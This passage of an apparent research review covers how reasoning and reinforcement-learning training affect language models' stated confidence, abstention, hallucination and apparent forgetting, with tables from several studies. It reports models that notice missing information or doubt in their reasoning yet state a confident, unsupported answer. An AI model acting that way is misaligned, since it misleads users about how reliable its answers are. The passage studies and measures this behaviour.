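This underconfidence depends on scoring the most common answer. If 30 of 50 attempts are right, a single attempt picked at random is right 60 per cent of the time, which matches the model's confidence. The spread of the model's answers therefore understates the accuracy of the most common answer, but not that of a single answer. The effect also seems limited to mathematics. On TriviaQA and SimpleQA, Nakkiran and colleagues found no underconfident models, with or without written steps. These were base models prompted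 to reason, so the result doesn't show how later training with RLVR would affect them.

### Confidence during reinforcement learning

Ma and colleagues tracked a model's confidence during RLVR. They trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance between answers fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so confidence was almost the same for every answer.

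They define this confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a full solution of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 99 per cent, that product would be less than 1 per cent, so the averages probably cover only the final answer or adjust for length. In any case, the rise concerns competition mathematics, not facts.

Across five mathematics tests, they also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures are for before and after RLVR:

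| Confidence taken from | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0 / 60.4% | 0.311 / 0.248 | 0.312 / 0.362 | 0.796 / 0.749 |
| Percentage the model states | 46.4 / 57.4% | 0.435 / 0.372 | 0.426 / 0.363 | 0.609 / 0.532 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) improved for both token probabilities and stated percentages. An overconfident model's ECE improves whenever its accuracy rises, even if its confidence never falls. Ma and colleagues therefore prefer the overconfidence error, which counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. Under their formula, this error could never be larger than the ECE, but the value they give after training is larger, so they must have averaged over the overconfident groups alone. The overconfidence error rose for token probabilities but fell for stated percentages. Both measures of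 confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and after training the stated percentages hardly separated them at all.

Even that result did not appear everywhere. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, ran the same kind of training on the same model and a version of the same problem collection. On mathematics, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.472 to 0.199, and AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.775. Accuracy rose from 43.9 to 70.6 per cent, which could explain the whole fall in ECE if average confidence stayed near 91 per cent. On programming, though, ECE fell by 0.236 while accuracy rose by only 0.126, so the model's stated confidence probably did fall there. A correctness reward gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately, but it does not reliably make stated confidence less accurate.

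### A penalty that rewards honest doubt

If the fault lies in a reward that ignores confidence, a reward that includes it should help. The usual choice is a squared-error penalty, known as the Brier score. The model states a confidence c, and the penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer turns out right and c² if it turns out wrong. When the answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is:

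p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c² = p × (1 − p) + (c − p)²

The model cannot change the p × (1 − p) part by choosing a different c. The other part is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so the model gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probability, p. If p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 0.6, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.4 for 1.

Damani and colleagues' method RLCR, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* summarises, subtracts this penalty from the correctness reward. The average reward becomes p² − (c − p)². When the stated confidence c equals the probability p of being right, answer A in the example earns 0.36 and answer B earns 0.16. The model should therefore still give A every time, but now with a stated confidence of 60 per cent. Because repeated samples would still all agree, only the stated confidence would show the model's uncertainty.

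Ma and colleagues object to combining accuracy and calibration in one reward. When a model is overconfident and its confident responses tend to be right, a training step that raises accuracy also raises average confidence, but better calibration requires lower confidence. Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the answer tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens separately for calibration. The confidence target combines the success rate of the whole group of attempts with the result of the individual attempt. Across the five mathematics tests, DCPO reached 60.8 per cent accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5 per cent and 0.139 for RLCR. When Ma and colleagues merged the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent and ECE rose to 0.258.

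The advantage of separation is not settled. DCPO penalises the absolute rather than squared difference between stated confidence and its target, which favours overstated confidence when the target is mixed. If 60 per cent of attempts succeed and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that cannot tell whether its answer is right then does best by stating 0.8, although its success rate is 0.6. In Fan and colleagues' runs, DCPO was more accurate than RLCR on mathematics but had a higher ECE, 0.217 against 0.159. Its ECE was also slightly higher than that of training on correctness alone.

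### Confidence that the model never tries

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, report that the problem exists before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled responses to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and two other open models, with each response stating a confidence. Fewer than 5 per cent of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

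Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. For a model choosing among a fixed set of confidence values, the push on each value is:

push on a value = its current probability × (its average reward − the average reward over all values)

If the model states "20 per cent" only once in a thousand responses, even a large reward for it has little effect on training. After Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not improve. The model had shifted probability among the few confidence values it used most, to match its average accuracy, but had not learned to give its wrong answers lower confidence.

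Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a short round of imitation before reinforcement learning. The model answers each problem 50 times. The researchers then give each response a new confidence, which is the average of the problem's success rate and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a problem solved in 20 of 50 attempts, right responses get 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The researchers pick equal numbers of responses for each confidence value and fine-tune the model on them. The model learns confidence from all of these responses but reasoning only from the correct ones. Across eight mathematics tests, using CalibSFT before RLCR lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863, with no loss of accuracy.

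Fan and colleagues replace the written number with two special tokens. They take the model's relative probability for one over the other as its confidence, and train that probability directly towards the target. Sampling a written number adds random error. If the true value is 0.6 and a model outputs 0.5 half the time and 0.7 the other half, its average squared penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always output 0.6. In one mathematics run, their method reached an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933, with accuracy of 75.3 per cent. They tested it only on mathematics and programming.

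All these methods train a report about the answer, whereas *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) changes the spread of the answers themselves. A correctness reward gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the model repeats it, so a repeated wrong answer can look as certain as a right one. The paper's method adds a bonus to right answers for agreeing with the other sampled answers and to wrong answers for disagreeing with them, so that agreement becomes a sign of correctness. When the bonus was used without the correctness reward, accuracy on the training task fell to about 3 per cent within 2,000 examples, because a model that is mostly wrong can collect the bonus by giving a different wrong answer each time.

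### Factual questions before and after the same run

Two of these experiments also measured calibration on factual questions on either side of a single training run. Yu and colleagues trained three instruct models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them without documents on others. They took confidence from the spread of meanings in 16 answers, on a scale where complete agreement gives 1 and 16 different meanings give 1/16. The table gives ECE before training, after training on correctness alone, and after training with the agreement bonus:

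| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.077 / 0.090 / 0.067 | 0.119 / 0.169 / 0.110 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.188 / 0.193 / 0.086 | 0.249 / 0.249 / 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.095 / 0.113 / 0.075 | 0.151 / 0.164 / 0.097 |

The correctness reward did clear damage in only one case, Llama on Natural Questions, where accuracy stayed at 45 per cent but ECE rose by 0.05 and AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.696. Each test had 1,000 questions, so most of the other changes are too small to mean much. The models wrote short answers with little or no reasoning, and the training questions were factual, so this run shows more about the effect of the reward itself than about reasoning training.

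Wang and colleagues come closer to the question. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics alone and then tested it on facts, using the confidence it stated after thinking:

| Training on mathematics | PopQA accuracy | PopQA ECE | TriviaQA ECE | WebQuestions ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 0.641 | 0.369 | 0.718 |
| Correctness reward | 21.4% | 0.720 | 0.414 | 0.704 |
| RLCR | 21.3% | 0.479 | 0.233 | 0.561 |
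| DCPO | 21.0% | 0.500 | 0.239 | 0.570 |
| CalibSFT alone | 21.1% | 0.257 | 0.152 | 0.301 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 21.2% | 0.322 | 0.107 | 0.363 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 21.2% | 0.280 | 0.083 | 0.303 |

With the correctness reward, the model recalled PopQA's obscure facts about as well as before, but its calibration got worse, as this view predicts. TriviaQA shows the same pattern, with accuracy going from 55.2 to 55.0 per cent. On WebQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, calibration error fell slightly, but accuracy rose from 21.9 to 26.0 per cent. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, as errors this large suggest, adding its accuracy to its calibration error gives its average confidence, which still rose from about 94 to 96 per cent. On PopQA, the same calculation gives a rise from about 85 to 93 per cent, although the model was right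 only about one time in five.

Every method in the table left PopQA accuracy at about 21 per cent, while ECE ranged from 0.257 to 0.720. A model's recall and its stated confidence can evidently change independently. The improvements in calibration also carried over from mathematics to factual questions, although the training included no factual questions. CalibSFT without RLCR achieved this partly by lowering confidence on all answers, since its AUROC on PopQA fell from 0.749 to 0.643. Adding RLCR after CalibSFT raised AUROC to 0.766.

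However, the correctness reward added only eight points to the model's overconfidence on PopQA, which was already 64 points before this run. Qwen3-8B had already been through instruction and reasoning training, so the larger loss may have happened in those earlier stages, or the model may never have learned to state a percentage accurately. We can't tell which from a base model's calibration over sampled answers, because that is a different measure. Wang and colleagues also report only one run with the correctness reward, so the eight points could be partly due to chance.

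The reward did little harm to the model's ranking of answers by confidence. AUROC fell from 0.749 to 0.728 on PopQA and was almost unchanged on TriviaQA, at 0.758 before and 0.760 after. The model still tended to state higher percentages for facts it knew, but the percentages were bunched near the top of the scale, and even a guess could get 90 per cent. Someone with a few hundred questions with known answers could correct the percentages by checking how often the model is right at each one.

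## Whether reasoning models stop saying they do not know

Most people don't ask a model to give a percentage confidence for each answer. They see only whether it answers or declines, so if it rarely declines, they can't tell when it is guessing. Figures OpenAI (2025) published with its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini suggest that a model can decline less often even while it answers more questions correctly.

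### Right, wrong and unanswered

OpenAI tested the two models and the earlier o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, its own set of questions about public facts on people. It reported a share of right answers and a hallucination rate. If both are shares of all questions, whatever remains is the share that got no answer:

| Model | PersonQA: right / wrong / no answer | SimpleQA: right / wrong / no answer |
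|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 / 16 / 37% | 47 / 44 / 9% |
| o3 | 59 / 33 / 8% | 49 / 51 / 0% |
| o4-mini | 36 / 48 / 16% | 20 / 79 / 1% |

The two rates cannot both count only attempted answers, because they would then add up to 100 per cent for every model, and o1's add up to 63 per cent on PersonQA. OpenAI nonetheless describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers.

On PersonQA, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, and so made twice as many errors. About 41 per cent of the additional answers were right, compared with 75 per cent of o1's answers, as one would expect if o3 had begun to answer questions on which o1 was uncertain. Some of the 12 additional right answers may be facts that o1 also stored but did not state.

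If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26. o3 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 of the credit for a right one.

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result to its size, since smaller models know less about the world. It observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and called for more research into the cause. Reasoning training alone can't explain the difference between o1 and o3, because OpenAI had also trained o1 to reason by reinforcement learning, and o1 left more than a third of the PersonQA questions unanswered.

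### Newer models

Five months later, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) showed that a reasoning model could decline far more often. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent of questions, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1 per cent, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. Per hundred questions, the newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones.

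Unless the model could have answered far more questions correctly than o4-mini, it must have declined mainly those it would have got wrong. If it could have answered only as many correctly as o4-mini and had skipped half the questions at random, it would have got about 12 per cent right instead of 22.

OpenAI blames the guessing on tests that count only right answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) makes the same criticism of four widely used benchmarks, which give no credit for declining to answer. It also cites an index by Jackson and colleagues that subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

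Later results have been mixed. Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 shows 50% knowledge accuracy but 89% hallucination rate* reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test that scores a wrong answer below an abstention. The two percentages cannot both be shares of all questions. If the 89 per cent is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not get right, GPT-5.4 answered about 44 per cent of all questions wrongly and declined only 5 or 6 per cent. Later models may decline less often than OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking-mini, though the two results come from different models and different tests.

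Anthropic's models decline to answer more often in at least some tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, includes a test with questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model answered 12.1 per cent of the questions wrongly, the lowest rate of the models compared, and tended to say it was unsure.

By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model abstained slightly less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was below that of Mythos 5 by less than the margin of error, and above that of every other Claude model. The same pattern appeared from o1 to o3, but for Mythos 5.1 the additional right and wrong answers roughly cancelled out.

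Such figures are hard to compare between companies. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a disclaimer that the scores in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra were the highest reached at any effort setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the model's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. None of these companies published the same model's abstention rate before and after reasoning training, so their figures can't isolate the effect of that training.

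### Questions that nobody could answer

Academic work has come closer to comparing models before and after reasoning training, though mostly on a different kind of question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. These questions may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events since the model's training, leave the asker's intention unclear or lack a necessary detail. For example, someone might ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight.

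Their main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. They defined abstention broadly enough to include a partial answer with a clear caveat. A small language model judged the responses and was right on 88 per cent of a hand-labelled sample.

Recall fell by an average of 24 per cent after reasoning training. As Ravikumar points out, that average covers only two pairs of models. One pairs Llama 3.3 70B with the version DeepSeek distilled from R1, and the other pairs Qwen 2.5 32B with a reasoning model called s1.1. Both reasoning models learned by imitation, so the figure is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

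Better evidence on that comes from Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention generally improved through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, except on questions that lacked a necessary detail, where it fell sharply during fine-tuning. Abstention then fell during RLVR, which used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check the models had followed. Results for the 70-billion-parameter models were consistent with this pattern.

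Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. The distilled Llama model followed the same trend, while o1 gave mixed results. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and the model sometimes made up a detail the problem lacked and carried on. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention recall in both reasoning and ordinary models.

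Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) later compared more models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, they tested six reasoning models against their instruct counterparts. The reasoning models were worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others, while the instruct models, taken together, showed the opposite pattern. The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning training. However, their main statistic is the gap between the two scores, which would also widen if reasoning training improved only the answers.

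### Refusals before and after reinforcement learning

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two base models and two instruct models, each on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

Refusals of unanswerable questions fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80 per cent relative to a low starting rate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30 per cent of one set of unanswerable mathematics problems to refusing 8 per cent.

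The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by deleting a condition, for instance, or making it vague. The reward was 1 for solving a solvable problem, 1 for declining an unanswerable one and 0 for everything else. The table gives results after ordinary training and after training with the mixture:

| Model | Unanswerable mathematics declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | School mathematics solved |
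|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 / 81% | 1 / 94% | 90 / 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 / 85% | 9 / 99% | 90 / 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 / 79% | 1 / 70% | 83 / 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 / 4% | 16 / 35% | 80 / 80% |

The mixture worked well in the three larger models but barely worked on mathematics in the smallest, which needed 30 per cent unanswerable problems to decline reliably. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by a few points, and by up to ten on a set of 40 competition problems. Faulty training data may explain some of this loss. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems by hand and found that about 13 per cent were not properly unanswerable, so training could have rewarded the model for declining problems it could have solved.

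With the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85 per cent of the unanswerable mathematics problems, nearly three times its rate before any reinforcement learning. That low starting rate means that much of the failure to decline existed before reinforcement learning.

The score of close to 99 per cent on the factual questions is less impressive than it looks, because a model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything that was not a calculation would score about the same. The factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, have no answer for anyone, and all the answerable questions in the experiment were mathematical or scientific problems.

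### One problem and ten updates

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, got a similar improvement from a single problem. The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, given the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the initial rate. They gave a frozen copy of the model a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if not. They did not give this instruction to the model being trained.

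The model was trained by on-policy distillation with the instructed copy as teacher. Each of the ten updates used 32 of the model's own responses to the payphone problem. The model and the copy differ most where the model is about to invent a rate and the copy is more likely to stop, so those points contribute most to the updates. Nobody supplied a correct answer or told the model that the problem was unanswerable.

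They tested the models on 744 questions in mathematics, history and graduate-level science. Each cell gives the result for the original model, for the original model with the instruction in its prompt, and for the trained model without it:

| Model | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.7 / 82.6 / 83.8% | 53.5 / 69.6 / 64.1% | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.3% |
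| Qwen3-4B | 90.6 / 90.3 / 87.1% | 47.0 / 74.8 / 86.1% | 0.0 / 0.6 / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.1 / 90.0 / 89.1% | 47.8 / 78.7 / 85.9% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 2.6% |

These tests included answerable questions from the same subjects, which showed that the two larger models had not learned to decline everything. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone problem and trained on that version, Qwen3-4B declined no more unanswerable questions than before. Five short prompts without any mathematics, each describing a situation with too little information, raised the share it declined to an average of 76.7 per cent. This suggests that the gain came from the missing information rather than the arithmetic. However, two intricate unanswerable problems, on which even the instructed copy hesitated, produced almost no gain.

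Li and Gu also looked for what had changed inside Qwen3-4B. They trained simple classifiers on the original model's activations to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.957 on the original model and 0.955 on the trained one, so the internal signal that separates the two kinds of question hardly changed.

In its reasoning, the original model identified the problem with nearly four in five of the unanswerable questions, but in 42.7 per cent of those cases it gave an unsupported answer anyway. These answers made up about a third of its responses to unanswerable questions, and most of the 53 per cent that it failed to decline. After ten updates, the model gave an unsupported answer in 4.5 per cent of the cases where it had identified the problem.

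### A reward for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues started from the observation that reasoning models usually noted within the first quarter of their reasoning that information was missing, then kept going. The models tended to write more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, whereas people who took a similar test spent about as long on both.

Their reward therefore penalises whatever the model writes after it first notes that something is missing:

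reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions the gap. Declining an unanswerable question counts as correct. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and declines after sentence 40 scores about 0.63. If it declines after sentence 12 instead, it scores about 0.92.

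Reinforcement learning with this reward improved abstention by an average of 14.7 per cent across four models and shortened their reasoning by 44 per cent. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points.

Abstention also improved without the efficiency term, both under a reward for correctness alone and under one that added a simple length penalty. All three rewards gave credit for declining unanswerable questions, which made up about 60 per cent of the training questions in each case. That credit probably accounts for most of the improvement. The efficiency term mainly shortened the reasoning. On unanswerable questions, reasoning fell from 1,261 tokens to 591, compared with 1,170 under the correctness reward. The simple length penalty cut it to 243 tokens but lowered accuracy by nine points.

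### A suppressed habit

For questions with missing information, these repairs suggest that reasoning training mainly weakens a model's habit of pointing out the gap, rather than its ability to recognise it. Ten updates on one problem are unlikely to have taught a model to recognise gaps in history and science questions. A two-sentence instruction restored much of the behaviour without any training, and the classifiers could detect from the original model's activations whether information was missing.

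The gradients in Li and Gu's experiment are consistent with this. The first update from the payphone problem pointed in much the same direction as an update from a batch of other unanswerable problems, with a cosine similarity of 0.81. Its similarity to an update that improves problem-solving was only 0.05. Declining to answer therefore seems to depend on a change that is shared across many questions and has little to do with problem-solving skill. This would explain why a reward for right answers could suppress declining everywhere and why one example could bring it back.

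But Li and Gu did not test Qwen3 before its reasoning training, so their experiment shows that the model can say it does not know, not that it once did so more often. The evidence that training suppressed this ability comes from the Tülu stages and from Shi and colleagues' runs. Those models had never declined to answer very often, so "suppressed" may be too strong a word.

A related fault has proved harder to repair. Ravikumar recounts experiments by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call unavailable software tools. Prompts reduced this only slightly, and preference training reduced it but also made the models less useful.

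### Missing premises and missing facts

A model that reads the payphone problem carefully can discover that it lacks a rate, which is missing for every reader. A question about who received a particular award in 2010 is complete, so a model that never learned the name cannot find a flaw in the wording and must rely on some signal about its own knowledge. Another model that did learn the name may be right to answer.

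Nearly all the experiments on abstention use questions that lack information needed to answer them. Even the history and science questions in Li and Gu's test were exam questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed the necessary context. AbstentionBench's closest test of unlearned facts is a set of questions whose answers changed after the models were trained. On those questions, models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less.

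Li and Gu expect that a stronger teacher or a search tool will still be necessary when neither the model's activations nor the instructed copy shows any sign of uncertainty about a fact. They also found that longer training on one problem made models decline more of the hard science questions, where a lack of knowledge can resemble a missing premise. Their test counts every such refusal as a mistake, although a user might prefer it to a wrong answer.

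The contrast between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini is the best evidence that reasoning models can return to saying they do not know facts they never learned, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the cause. It is at least plausible that models keep the information they need to recognize what they do not know, since Wang, Luo and colleagues found that rewarding Qwen3-8B for correct mathematics barely changed how well its stated confidence ranked its factual answers from most to least likely to be correct.

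Researchers could test this by extending Shi and colleagues' experiment. Before training, they would ask each model a set of answerable factual questions many times and sort the questions by how often it was right. After training it on the unanswerable mathematics, they would count right, wrong and declined answers in each group. If the model mostly declined questions it had never answered correctly, practice with missing premises would have taught it to decline when it lacks the knowledge. If it declined questions it had always answered correctly just as often, it would only have learned to decline factual questions in general.

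## Whether a wrong answer shows a missing fact

When a model answers a question wrongly after reasoning training, it may have lost the fact or failed to recall it. It may also have guessed correctly before the training, or it may now write the right answer in a form the grader cannot read. To choose between the rival views, researchers need to rule out some of these explanations. Harmon and colleagues tracked which answers change when a model receives further training. Calderon and colleagues worked out which facts a model stores but cannot recall.

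### Answers lost and answers gained

Besides forgetting, Harmon and colleagues count changes from wrong to right, which they call *backward transfer*. For a test of N questions:

forgetting = (questions right before and wrong after) / N

backward transfer = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

The change in average accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting. In the Llama-3.1-8B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, 9.4 per cent of answers went from right to wrong (forgetting) and 10.3 per cent went from wrong to right (backward transfer), after a correction for guessing. These figures cover a group of 19 subjects such as history, law, geography and economics. About one answer in five had changed, but average accuracy rose by only about one point.

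*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) uses this question-by-question count without correcting for guessing, so a lucky guess that later fails would count as a lost answer.

### How much of the loss is guesswork

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random from the k options. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess, and for every k − 1 failed guesses there should be one lucky one. If a is the model's accuracy:

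lucky answers = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

A lucky answer before training becomes apparent forgetting if the model gets the same question wrong afterwards. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens and subtract it, setting any negative result to zero:

chance forgetting = (lucky answers before) × (share of answers wrong after)

adjusted forgetting = raw forgetting − chance forgetting

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 per cent and raw forgetting is 10 per cent. Before training, 20 per cent of the answers were wrong, so about 6.7 per cent were correct by luck, since a random guess among four options is wrong three times as often as it is right. Multiplying 6.7 per cent by the 30 per cent of answers that were wrong after training gives 2 per cent, so chance explains two points and adjusted forgetting is 8 per cent. Harmon and colleagues give about 6 per cent for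 this example, which does not follow from their formula. Excluding lucky answers, the model knew about 73 per cent of the answers before training, so it lost roughly a ninth of what it knew.

The formula can subtract too little. It treats a lucky answer as no more likely than any other to be wrong the next time, but a model that had to guess before training will often have to guess again. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions, guesses on the other 40, and neither learns nor forgets anything in training. It guesses 10 correctly the first time, and on average 7.5 of those will be wrong the second time. The formula subtracts only 3, so the model appears to have forgotten the answers to 4.5 per cent of the questions.

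Real models do not guess at random, and a model that favours the same option both times will change fewer answers than random guessing would. The results for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, give a rough idea of the remaining noise. Harmon and colleagues suspect that this training left the model largely unchanged, because its mathematics scores hardly improved. After the correction, it still lost 1.3 per cent of the questions and gained 1.4 per cent. A loss of one or two percentage points in another model is therefore weak evidence that it forgot anything.

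Chance also affects the training itself. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. The three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of mathematics, common sense and logic. The lowest-scoring version left out the requested answer line on 41 per cent of the questions, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the others. A researcher who had trained only that version might have concluded that the training data damaged the model. Harmon and colleagues compared models that other groups had released, so they could not measure how much a second training run would have changed each result.

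### Losses by subject and by model

The comparison covers almost 30 combinations of model and training. Harmon and colleagues used 12 public multiple-choice tests with close to 100 subjects between them, and sorted the subjects into nine groups. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting moderate if it lies between 10 and 20 per cent, low if it is below that range and high if it is above. These are some of their figures for adjusted forgetting, as percentages of all questions in each group:

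| Model | Training | Culture | Knowledge | Liberal arts | Science and technology | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction training | 15.2 | 15.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning, from the base model | 15.7 | 13.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | Distillation, from the base model | 18.8 | 15.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction training | 25.3 | 20.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 10.8 |
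| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | Distillation, from the base model | 29.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | Reasoning on mixed subjects | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 14B | Reasoning on code | 20.9 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Reasoning on code | 21.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| OpenMath2 8B | Mathematics | 49.9 | 33.8 | 32.1 | 24.8 | 28.8 |

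Reasoning training that started from a base model caused no more forgetting than ordinary instruction training did. QwQ-32B lost 5.4 per cent of the questions and gained 10.3 per cent, while the instruct model built from the same base lost 6.7 per cent and gained 8.2 per cent. Harmon and colleagues note that research on sequential training has often reported much heavier forgetting than they found in models that people use.

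Larger models lost less. After light training on a small set of worked solutions, the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of s1.1 lost 7.7, 5.3 and 3.9 per cent, even though the larger ones had more right answers to lose. Narrower training was associated with larger losses. The two Nemotron models, trained to reason about code, lost several times as much as OpenThinker2, which was trained on a broader mixture. But these models also differ in size and starting model, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results of large-scale training.

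The high figures for culture and knowledge are poor evidence that factual knowledge declines most. The group names are misleading. The culture group consists of two tasks, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and choosing a film similar to those on a list. The knowledge group includes two sets of general-knowledge questions, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories. History, geography and law are in the liberal arts group, and medicine and biology are in science and technology. Losses in those two groups were much smaller in most of the models.

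The comparison may hide losses. On the test that supplies most of the academic subjects, the base models answered directly while the reasoning models wrote out their steps. A reasoning model could therefore have used those steps to recover a fact it could no longer recall directly.

The other feature is the multiple-choice format. The distilled Llama model had no net gain or loss in the liberal arts, but its TriviaQA score fell by 16 points in Yao and colleagues' comparison. TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer, while a multiple-choice test lists it among the options. The two tests cover different facts, so the contrast does not prove that the model still stores the answers it stopped producing, but a multiple-choice count could easily miss a loss in the ability to produce them.

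### Right answers in the wrong form

Some of the largest losses were partly failures to follow instructions. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers from the code models and found that the models sometimes ignored the request to answer with a letter. If the options were numbers, a model might reply with the number, and the Nemotron models often placed the answer inside Python code. Harmon and colleagues suspect this was the main reason for the code models' losses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which lost 21.4 per cent overall, sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

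OpenMath2's scores also suggest that a wrong answer doesn't always show a missing fact. Its developers trained it on mathematics, yet its score on the mathematics group, adjusted for guessing, fell from 30.5 to 15.0 per cent. The training is much more likely to have changed how the model answers than to have destroyed half of its mathematical knowledge, and a change in how it answers would also have lowered its scores in history and medicine.

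The prompt alone could change how much a model appeared to have forgotten. Harmon and colleagues found a lot of apparent forgetting when they gave Qwen's code-trained base models the chat-style prompt they used for instruct models. They found much less when they first showed the models a few worked examples of the expected format. The weights were the same in both cases, so lost facts could not explain the difference.

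Answer format may not explain all of the apparent forgetting. Harmon and colleagues added a language-model judge for the conference version of their work, because it can recognise a right answer in an unexpected form. They still describe the code models' forgetting as consistently high.

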